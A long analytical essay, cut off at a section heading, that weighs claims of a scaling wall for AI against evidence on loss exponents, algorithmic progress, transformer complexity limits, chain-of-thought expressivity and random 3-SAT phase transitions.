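In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that if we define accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the previous model, and each was noticeably better, but hardly 70 times better. OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model, shows that steady gains on a mathematics test required exponentially growing compute. Computer scientists usually take exponential growth in resources as a sign that a problem, or at least the chosen approach to it, is intractable, because brute-force search behaves the same way.

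Growth like this cannot last long. Ord cites estimates that compute is rising fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. If a training run costs $100 million now and hardware gets no cheaper, the run ten years later would cost about $100 trillion, close to the annual output of the world economy.

Neil Thompson and co-authors had given a similar warning in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). In standard statistical theory, error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so making it k times smaller takes k^2 times as much data. If the model grows in proportion to the data, the computation needed for training grows as k^4. They later estimated that for image recognition it actually grows as about k^9, which means that halving the error takes about 500 times as much computation. They concluded that progress along the same lines would soon become unaffordable,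 and that the field needed far more efficient methods.

Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi go further in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), arguing that the small exponents make it intractable "by any reasonable measure" to raise language models to the reliability that science requires. They suspect that the mechanism that gives the models their learning power also causes errors to accumulate, because it turns well-behaved random inputs into outputs with many extreme values.

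Together these works make a serious case for intractability. The same shallow curve has appeared across many orders of magnitude of compute, so it may come from the problem itself rather than an engineering mistake. Reliable human-level performance could require more compute than anyone can afford. Ord does not draw this conclusion himself. He points out that the benefits of a better model may grow much faster than its accuracy, and that AI systems may become good enough to improve their own algorithms before further scaling becomes unaffordable.

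### A high power is not an exponential

Solving the formula for compute gives

C = (A / (L − L∞))^(1/α).

With α = 0.05, the required compute is a polynomial of degree 20 in 1/ε, where ε is the excess loss, so each halving of ε multiplies the compute by about a million. If the compute grew exponentially, say as 2^(1/ε), the multiplier would increase with each halving. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 would multiply the compute by about a thousand, the next halving by about a million, and the one after that by about a trillion.

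Ord grants that the required resources grow polynomially but answers that the powers in practical algorithms rarely exceed 3, so a 20th power is hardly better than an exponential. This is a fair reply, because the PAC definition counts any polynomial in 1/ε as efficient, even one of degree 20, which can be impractical.

The degree is probably too high, because the 2020 fits had no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out the floor can easily make exponents look less than half their true size. If the true compute exponent is twice the fitted one, halving the excess loss takes a thousand times the compute rather than a million. The 2022 Chinchilla fit, by Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind, includes a floor of about 1.69 nats per token. Its exponents imply an α of about 0.15 when developers split compute optimally between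 model size and data, so halving the excess loss takes about 90 times the compute. Even this figure is rough, because Barkeshli and colleagues find that the Chinchilla formula often fits worse than simpler ones.

The floor also explains why the best loss for each amount of compute flattens on the Chinchilla chart instead of following a straight line, as a power law would on those axes. Ord counts this bend against scaling and concludes that the compute required grows even faster than polynomially. If the floor is 1.69 nats, a model with a loss of 2 can never reach 1. But its excess loss is only 0.31 nats, which can keep halving, and each halving multiplies the compute required by the same factor. Even a perfect predictor of fair coin tosses has a loss of one bit per toss, so a floor on the loss does not show that a task is intractable.

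The o1 chart does show that the compute required grows exponentially with the test score. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points, going from 40 to 90 percent takes 100,000 times the compute. But the score cannot exceed 100 percent, so this exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely.

Intractability is about how the computation needed grows with the size of the input, and neither kind of chart shows this. Along a loss curve, the task stays the same and only the required accuracy changes.

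### The limits of one method

Even a perfectly exponential scaling curve would show only how one method behaves. Suppose someone measured how long it takes to test whether a number is prime by dividing it by every integer from 2 up to its square root. The time would grow about tenfold for every two extra digits, and a 100-digit number would take around 10^50 divisions. The curve would be exact and would hold at every scale, yet a polynomial-time algorithm for testing primality has been known since 2002. A measured curve gives an upper bound on the resources needed to solve a problem, but showing that the problem is intractable requires a lower bound that applies to every method.

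The most important algorithmic change of the past decade, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, does not fit Ord's argument that better algorithms have not changed how AI scales. Ord argues that they reduce the compute needed by a constant factor each year and leave the exponent alone, as if someone kept making an exponential-time algorithm three times faster. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory. Transformers replaced them, and according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, their advantage over LSTMs grows as models scale up. A constant-factor improvement would give the same advantage at every scale.

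*Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Preetum Nakkiran, 2021) bears on how good the exponent could get. It proves that there is a single learner whose error, on every data distribution, falls with more data at the best rate that any learner within a given time limit can achieve. This learner doesn't need to know which distribution it faces, and it runs only slightly longer than the limit.

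The construction adapts Levin's universal search. In a simple version, the learner lists all possible programs in order and, given n examples, considers the first log n of them. It trains each one on part of the data, stops any that exceed the time limit, and keeps whichever predicts the remaining data best. As n grows, the learner eventually considers the best program for the distribution, and from then on it does about as well as that program. Trying log n programs increases the running time by only a logarithmic factor.

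Nakkiran presents this as a theoretical curiosity, and the method would be impractical. If the best learner is a 100-bit program, it might be around position 2^100 on the list, and a learner working through the list would need 2^(2^100) examples to reach it. The theorem is still useful here because it separates the exponent of today's networks from the best exponent that any learner could have on the same data. Nobody knows that best exponent for language. Ord himself takes the human mind, which does not need an entire internet of text, as evidence that much more efficient methods exist.

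### How fast the cost is falling

Scaling curves describe particular methods, so they shift when the methods improve. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

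These are the costs of running a model, so they do not translate directly into training costs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence. It puts many benchmarks on one scale of capability and combines that scale with data on how much compute each model took to train. It estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, compared with the threefold fall Ord used.

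If the sixfold rate also applied to loss, it would offset a factor of a thousand in about four years and a factor of a million in about eight. With compute also growing fourfold a year, those times would drop to just over two years and just over four.

More evidence came in December 2026, when Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic has clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations by the figure Ord uses, so these much stronger models used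 at most five times as much. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high. Estimates like the sixfold one depend on such figures. If the overestimate is greater for recent models than for older ones, the true gain in efficiency is larger than estimated.

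The trend may not continue. The cost of reaching a fixed score can also fall while the cost of reaching the best score rises, and Ord suspects that roughly this has happened with AI agents. Whether researchers can keep finding improvements at this pace is a separate question about returns to research effort. But a forecast that extends the 2020 curve and holds the method fixed has been wrong for several years running, and Thompson and co-authors had named better methods as the way to avoid the costs it projected.

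### Loss and capability

The argument from scaling curves also assumes that a model must have a very low loss to be very capable. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as about a coin toss. The proposal led to a useful dispute about what loss measures.

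Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of them. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss therefore fell by about 23 percent between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced original mathematics, well short of a halving. Excess loss, the amount above the lowest achievable loss, must have fallen by a larger percentage, but nobody knows that minimum for this data. If it were 0.5, excess loss would have fallen by a little under half.

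Small cuts in loss can matter a lot because they add up over a long text. If a model's loss falls by 0.1 nats per token, the probability it assigns to a typical 1,000-token passage rises by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43.

Most of the progress between 2023 and 2025 barely showed up in the loss. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Pachocki's measure covers only pretraining. It also leaves out chain of thought, which improves a model's answers but does not lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

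Kaplan raises this as one of his objections to the proposal, comparing loss with Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the numbers. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

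Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tests the same point on 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch's capability index from its perplexity and release date. At equal perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. About half of progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction.

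Kaplan adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it treats text that occurs as impossible, yet it could be brilliant. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behavior. He would still track loss, along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

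Even judged by loss alone, the results count against the idea of a wall. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. In February 2026, Ord had written in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that adding compute was becoming less effective for pretraining. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and more from 2027.

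Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artifact. Recent models may train on more code, which would lower their loss on a sample of code without making them better in general. Ivanov found that code, web text and other material gave nearly the same results for open models, which is evidence against this explanation, but OpenAI's models could differ. The sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. A faster fall in loss is compatible with Ord's main point if it came from new methods rather than more compute.

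Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in one two-year period as in the two years before it, with the change in April 2024. The size of one point depends on the statistical model behind the index, so neither a straight line nor a bend in the scores proves much about the difficulty of intelligence.

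Repeated attempts can provide the reliability that concerns Coveney and Succi, even without a low average error, if a reliable test can identify correct answers. If a model solves a problem in 30 percent of attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time. Their worry has more force where no such test exists.

### Where scaling exponents come from

If the data alone determined the exponent, no learner could improve it. The argument therefore depends partly on why the curves have the shape they do, and there are several theories about that.

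One popular theory attributes the curves to power laws in the data. Suppose predicting text takes many separate skills, and the k-th most common one is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A model that has learned the n most common skills still fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to n^(−a). The loss then follows a power law with exponent a. With a = 0.1, halving the remaining loss requires learning about 1,000 times as many skills, most of them very rare. Word frequencies do follow a power law of this general kind, known as Zipf's law.

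In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed another theory, which treats learning as fitting a smooth function on a surface with d independent directions of variation. They derived an exponent of about 4/d for the number of parameters, so the measured value of about 0.076 would mean that d is around 50. As with the minimax rate, the exponent gets smaller as d grows.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling requires power laws in the data. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking along randomly chosen links. Nothing in this data follows a power law. Small transformers trained to predict the next point still produced power-law scaling curves, with average exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the results much better than exponential curves did.

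A power law therefore doesn't show that a problem is hard, since this task is very easy. A program can solve it by counting how often each point follows each other point, and the program's excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of observed steps. Halving the excess loss takes twice as much data with counting, and about 2.5 times as much with a transformer whose exponent is 0.75. So even on this simple task, the exponent depends on the transformer and is not the best possible.

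The same researchers trained small transformers on real text and on simplified imitations of it. The exponent for parameters changed steadily with the unpredictability of the text, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. At that value, a model of fixed size needs four times as much data to halve its excess loss, though part of the remaining loss can be reduced only by using a larger model.

These experiments do not rule out the theory of rare skills, which may still explain much of the scaling curve for language. If the theory is right, a learner that has to see every skill in action faces a lower bound on data, whatever algorithm it uses. This bound does not apply to a learner that can work out rare skills from common ones.

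### Training cost against reasoning depth

A better test would make the problem larger and record how the resources needed to solve it grow. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) did this for logical reasoning. Each puzzle gives the model a list of facts and rules, such as "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. The researchers wrote a complete proof for each candidate, then broke three of the proofs by removing or reversing one statement in each, so the model cannot find the answer without following the chains of reasoning.

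They controlled how rich the logic was and the depth D, the number of steps from the facts to the conclusion. For each setting they trained a language model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers. They counted the training steps T it took to reach 90 percent accuracy on new puzzles. In every case the results fitted a power law, T ∝ D^γ.

| Logic | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
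|---|---|---|
| "If-then" rules only | 1.05 | about 2 times |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | about 3 times |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | about 3.4 times |
| Adding "or" and "for all" | 2.60 | about 6 times |

They also fitted exponential curves and compared the two fits using the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models. The power law scored better by at least 13.9 points in every setting, and statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as strong evidence.

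The exponent also depended on the training method. With "and" rules, it was 2.36 when the model saw only puzzles of the full depth, 1.70 with a mixture of depths, and 1.33 when the depth increased gradually. With the mixture, an older reinforcement learning algorithm gave an exponent of 2.05 instead of 1.70. So Ord's claim that algorithmic progress only reduces the constant factor does not hold here either.

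These results support only limited conclusions. The training runs for the richest logic reached a depth of only about 14. T counts training steps, and deeper puzzles probably need longer answers, so total compute may grow faster than T. Models also did no better than chance on puzzles about three times as deep as those they had trained on. Most importantly, an ordinary program can solve each puzzle in time proportional to the length of the proofs, so the puzzles are not NP-hard. An exponential cost would therefore have shown a weakness in the training method more than a difficulty in the problem. Some researchers had suspected that transformers have such a weakness in long chains of reasoning, but Wang and colleagues found no sign of it in the cost of training.

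### What intractability would look like in the data

Evidence of intractability would have to come from experiments like this one, that vary problem size and hold accuracy fixed. The computation required would have to multiply by about the same factor each time the size grew by a fixed amount. The experiments would also have to cover a wide range of sizes, because power-law and exponential growth look alike over a short range, as in this comparison of a power law with exponent 2.6 and an exponential that doubles with every five units of size.

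| Problem size | Cost under the power law | Cost under the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 | 37 | 64 |
| 80 | 220 | 16,000 |
| 160 | 1,400 | 1 billion |

The pattern would also have to hold across different methods. If several unrelated kinds of learner showed the same exponential growth, and it persisted despite better algorithms, intermediate steps and easier practice problems, the difficulty would probably come from the problem itself. A reduction from a problem that theorists already believe to be hard would make the case much stronger.

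One measurement of AI agents comes close to the first part of this pattern. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes 70-minute tasks half the time would then complete one-minute tasks 99 percent of the time, but 700-minute tasks only once in about 1,000 attempts. Repeating the whole task until it worked would take exponentially more attempts as tasks got longer.

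The task would take far less effort if the agent could check its work along the way. It could split the 700-minute task into ten parts, each taking two attempts on average, for a total of 20 short attempts. Ord also reports that a later analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so the success rate declines more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts.

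Code-breaking fits the whole pattern. With a good modern cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the work of the best known attack, and decades of research have barely changed that. No comparable measurements exist for the tasks in ordinary human work. Even if they did, they would be evidence of intractability rather than proof, because someone might still find a better algorithm, as happened with 3-SAT in October 2026.

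## Does the transformer architecture cap what a model can compute?

A trained transformer carries out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it writes each token, which limits what it can compute in a single pass. It can overcome most of this limit by writing down intermediate steps or using tools, but both take extra time.

### What one pass can do

A transformer is a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and it represents each token of the text as a list of numbers. At each position, a layer takes a weighted average of the numbers at that position and earlier ones, which is called attention, and then does a small calculation on the result. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't change the number of steps that can build on one another.

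The corresponding measure for a circuit is its depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 consists of the yes/no problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. For example, such circuits can compute the parity of n bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. For each odd k, one gate checks whether at least k bits are 1 and another checks whether at most k are. A second-level gate for each pair outputs 1 if both checks succeed, and a single third-level gate outputs 1 if any pair succeeded. The depth is three for every n.

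Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in TC0, provided that its numbers have at most c log n bits for an input of n tokens and some constant c. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a three-level circuit can list them all with their outputs. The only operation that involves all n tokens at once is addition, and threshold gates can add n numbers in some constant depth s. A transformer with m layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

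3 + (9 + 2s) × m,

which does not depend on n. David Chiang extended the result in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) to numbers far more precise than any practical model uses.

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, which lets developers train it on huge amounts of text and keeps its depth constant however long the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as easy to parallelize has similar limits.

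### Which of the limits have proofs?

Evaluating a circuit probably lies outside TC0. The task is to find the circuit's output, given a description of its gates and the values of its input bits. If each gate depends on the one before it, the obvious method has to work through them in order. Every problem in P reduces to circuit evaluation, so if circuit evaluation were in TC0, all of P would be.

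*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) adds two tasks that look easier but that one pass cannot solve in general if L ≠ NL. The first is 2-SAT, the version of SAT with two variables per clause, and the second is deciding whether a series of permitted moves leads from a start to a goal. L ≠ NL is a conjecture like P ≠ NP, but about algorithms whose memory grows only as log n.

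| What one pass cannot do on long enough inputs | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Take a majority vote, if its numbers have a fixed number of bits | AC0 ≠ TC0 | Proved in the 1980s |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix | None | |
| Solve 2-SAT or find a series of moves | L ≠ NL | Open |
| Evaluate a circuit | TC0 ≠ P | Open |

AC0 is the weaker class that allows only "and", "or" and "not" gates. The result on the permanent combines two theorems. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is not in the strictest common version of TC0, in which a very simple rule generates the circuit for each input length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a later theorem that puts transformers in this version. But no one knows an efficient way to compute the permanent, so we learn little about transformers in particular from this result.

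The two open questions appear to have remained open through 2026. In August, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed TC0 = P as a possibility. OpenAI then proved that random choices do not help algorithms with logarithmic memory, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the company's theory results as of 7 October, includes no separation of TC0 from P. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November does not separate them either. *Computational Complexity* explains that even the Boolean counterpart of that result, still unproved, concerns counting the solutions of NP problems, which is probably much harder than anything in P.

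TC0 ≠ P is still a reasonable conjecture, but the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) seemed reasonable too. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that researchers had derived many other hardness results from ETH.

### Combining two facts

The theorems about TC0 do not specify how long an input has to be before a transformer fails. Peng and colleagues obtained a limit with actual numbers, though only for a single layer. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. One layer cannot answer all such questions if

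H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where H is the number of attention heads (attention operations that run side by side), d is the number of values each head outputs, p is the number of bits per value, and the logarithm is to base 2.

The proof counts how much information reaches the position that produces the answer. Each of the H heads delivers d sums and one total weight from the list of professions, at p bits each, for a total of H(d + 1)p bits. The list can contain n log n bits. A single layer cannot first look up John's mother and then select her entry, so that position would need the whole list, which does not fit when n log n exceeds H(d + 1)p.

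A single layer with GPT-3's 96 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value can pass on about 198,000 bits, so the limit takes effect at about 14,400 people. With twice as many people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18 percent on random lists. A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first can find that John's mother is Helen and the second can look up Helen's profession.

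Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a similar limit for any fixed number of layers m, without any unproved assumption. Their task is a chain of m lookups, each of which uses the result of the one before. A transformer with m layers cannot do it if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4m)),

where n is now the length of the prompt, while one with m + 1 layers can do it even if it is very small. For two layers as wide as GPT-3's, the limit applies only to prompts of more than about 10^1355 tokens. The theorem establishes that depth matters in principle, but it places no restriction on any prompt that a person could write.

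### Tracking a long sequence of swaps

Five cards lie in a row, and each instruction swaps the cards in two positions. The task is to give the final order.

| Positions to swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 3 | A C B D E |
| 3 and 5 | A C E D B |

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as evaluating any logical formula. Theorists doubt that constant-depth threshold circuits can evaluate formulas of every length, but they have no proof. These circuits can track rearrangements of four objects.

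One pass can still handle very long sequences. The network can merge each pair of neighboring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge those results in pairs, and so on. Five cards have only 120 possible orders, so each merge is a lookup in a table of 14,400 pairs. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging, and a million take 20. If each round used four layers, a 96-layer network could handle about 16 million swaps, more than fit in a prompt. A network might not learn this method in training, but the architecture allows it. Circuit evaluation is harder because the combined effect of many gates may have no short description, so nobody knows how to merge them in this way.

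The swaps are much simpler to track if the model writes out the new order after each one, because each line then depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. A thousand swaps take about 5,000 tokens. With an error rate of one line in 10,000, the model gets all thousand lines right about 90 percent of the time.

### What written steps add

The theorem about TC0 explicitly excludes chain of thought, in which the model reads its own earlier output. Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the problems a transformer can solve in a polynomial number of written steps are exactly those in P. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect this and related results.

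| Written steps for an input of length n | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything that takes about n steps of ordinary computation, and nothing that needs much more than n^2 |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a computer can solve |

The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer cannot erase its own tokens, so each new token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's current position on the tape. Attention then finds the last time the machine was at that position and retrieves the symbol it wrote there, which is the symbol the machine reads next.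 This takes the same number of layers at every step.

These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Training on intermediate steps can make those weights much easier to find.

Transformers also keep gaining power as their step budget grows. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable step budget r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that transformers with r(n) steps cannot. For example, transformers can solve more problems with n^1.01 steps than with n. Translating between transformers and Turing machines in both directions gives only a coarse version of this result, in which the larger budget is the ninth power of the smaller. To sharpen it, Le and colleagues assume that a slightly larger budget adds nothing, then show, by padding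 inputs with meaningless symbols, that the next increase would add nothing either. Repeating the argument eventually implies that even the ninth power adds nothing, which contradicts the coarse version.

### Tools and external memory

A model that can run code can leave a long calculation to an ordinary computer. For the card problem, it can write a program of a few lines that processes a million swaps in about a second. The model itself only has to write the right program and read the result.

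The theorems assume that a model can look back at everything it has written, but a real model can attend to only a limited number of tokens, a million or so in some cases. With external memory, it can carry out a much longer calculation by saving notes in a file and reading them back. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing language model, with no change to its weights, could simulate a universal Turing machine when connected to a memory it could read and write.

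### Can agents do and check long tasks?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that the number of operations a language model performs limits which tasks it can do correctly. They estimate that a model performs about N^2 × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the number of values used to represent each token. In their view, a model given a task that requires more operations than this cannot do it correctly and must "hallucinate". They conclude that agents, systems that use a model to act on their own, cannot reliably carry out such tasks or check one another's work on them.

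N^2 × d estimates the number of steps in one pass, and one pass cannot complete a calculation that requires more. But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Results on chain of thought show that a model that writes enough steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including those that take n^3 steps or more.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models get past the ceiling, because each pass still has the same limited complexity and because the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many tasks. The first reason fails, since a long calculation can consist entirely of easy steps. The second is a real constraint, but it depends on the token budget, so it is not a fixed ceiling. They also accept that several models working together can do more than one, but a single model that makes many passes and reads its earlier output is much like several copies that read one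 another's output.

The paper's examples have problems even for one pass. One is the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n^3 operations. Writing out both matrices takes at least 2n^2 tokens, so N^2 is at least 4n^4, and the paper's own formula allows more than the roughly n^3 operations required. Faster multiplication methods also exist. The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems need more than a given amount of time but does not identify which ones, so each example would need its own lower bound.

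A single pass is limited by how many steps it can run in sequence, rather than by its total number of operations. Sikka and Sikka base their ceiling on total operations, which they measured at about 109 billion for a 17-token prompt on a small Llama model. A single pass may fail on tasks far below that ceiling. Evaluating a circuit of 10,000 gates takes only about 10,000 operations, but if the gates form one long chain, the pass may have too few sequential steps to finish.

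Their main example of checking is a claim that a certain route through 20 cities is the shortest. They assume that the checker uses no shortcuts and so has to compare about 10^17 routes. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps, which an agent could run on a laptop. Exact checking can become infeasible with many more cities, but that is true for human planners and ordinary software too.

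Many other answers are easy to check. Adding up the distances is enough to confirm that a route is shorter than 500 kilometers. Agents can also use a program to do the checking. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP is verified in Lean, a language in which an ordinary computer program checks every step of a proof.

The theorems about transformers limit what a model can compute in a single forward pass, which is one component of an agent. These limits apply in full when a model has to answer immediately, so a user who demands a one-word answer to a long calculation should expect mistakes.

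### The cost of extra steps

Avoiding the limit takes more time when the model is running. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a model cannot produce a chain of thought all at once. At 100 tokens per second, a million tokens take almost three hours. Attention also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a chain ten times longer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

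A polynomial number of steps can therefore be far too many. With an input of 10,000 tokens, n^2 steps would mean writing 100 million tokens, which would take about 12 days at the same speed. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* describes polynomially many passes through a large model as "likely intractable in practice".

An ordinary program could do 100 million simple steps in a fraction of a second. The model therefore needs the most computation for work that nobody knows how to turn into a program, where every step requires the model's judgment.

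## Do phase transitions in random SAT predict a wall for AI reasoning?

When we keep adding clauses to a random SAT formula, it changes abruptly from almost surely satisfiable to almost surely unsatisfiable. SAT solvers are slowest near this phase transition, and tests in 2025 found that language models make the most mistakes there. The same year, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles past a certain size. These findings are weak evidence for a wall, a level of difficulty beyond which AI reasoning stops working. The phase transition is a property of one distribution of formulas, every solver faces it, and the models in these tests failed on problems far too small for the transition to explain the failures.

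### A threshold near 4.27 clauses per variable

To make a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, we pick three variables at random for each clause and negate each one with probability 1/2. The ratio m/n measures how tightly constrained the formula is.

Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so the average number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^m. This average shrinks to zero when the ratio m/n exceeds about 5.19, so almost no formula beyond that point is satisfiable. The real threshold is lower, near 4.27, because a few formulas with enormously many solutions keep the average high. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, the average is about 10^40, yet almost every formula has no solution.

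In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested a standard backtracking procedure, which sets one variable at a time and reverses its choices when it reaches a contradiction, on random formulas with up to 50 variables. The work peaked at a ratio of about 4.3, where half the formulas were satisfiable. Formulas with lower ratios were easier because they have many solutions, and those with higher ratios were easier because contradictions turn up early. In 1994, Scott Kirkpatrick and Selman applied a method from the physics of phase transitions. They found that the range of ratios over which formulas go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable narrows roughly as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of variables, and estimated the threshold at about 4.17.

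Formulas at the high-ratio end of this easy–hard–easy pattern are easy only compared with those near the threshold. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above the threshold, proofs of unsatisfiability in the system that most solvers use are exponentially long. At higher ratios, their length grows more slowly with the number of variables.

### What mathematicians have proved

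Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that each clause length k has a fixed threshold, and they proved it for k = 2, where the threshold is 1. Ehud Friedgut later showed that the change happens within a range of ratios whose width shrinks to zero as n grows, but his theorem did not rule out that the range keeps moving. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) proved that the threshold is fixed for all sufficiently large k. One half of the proof, as written, requires k to be at least 3,269.

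The remaining cases were proved in 2026. Carenini's *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* gave a better bound on the width of the transition, but it was still too weak to prove the conjecture. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) recounts that Carenini then proved the conjecture for every k ≥ 3, and that an OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterward.

OpenAI's proof counts fixed variables, those that have the same value in every solution. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all the clause's variables are fixed, each to the value that fails to satisfy the clause. If 200 of 1,000 variables are fixed, a random 3-SAT clause makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability (200/2,000)^3, or one in a thousand. The proof shows that for 3-SAT with n variables, the number of fixed variables, averaged over the process of adding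 clauses, grows no faster than the cube root of n. The point at which a formula becomes unsatisfiable therefore varies little between formulas, and a further argument shows that it approaches a fixed ratio of clauses to variables as n grows.

No one has yet proved the exact threshold for 3-SAT. Physicists predicted a value of about 4.267 more than twenty years ago, and *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) proves that the threshold is at most 4.26679. Older analyses of simple algorithms show that it is at least 3.52. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) gives an exact but complicated formula for the threshold, and lists as an open problem whether the formula matches the physicists' value at small k.

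### Why formulas near the threshold are hard

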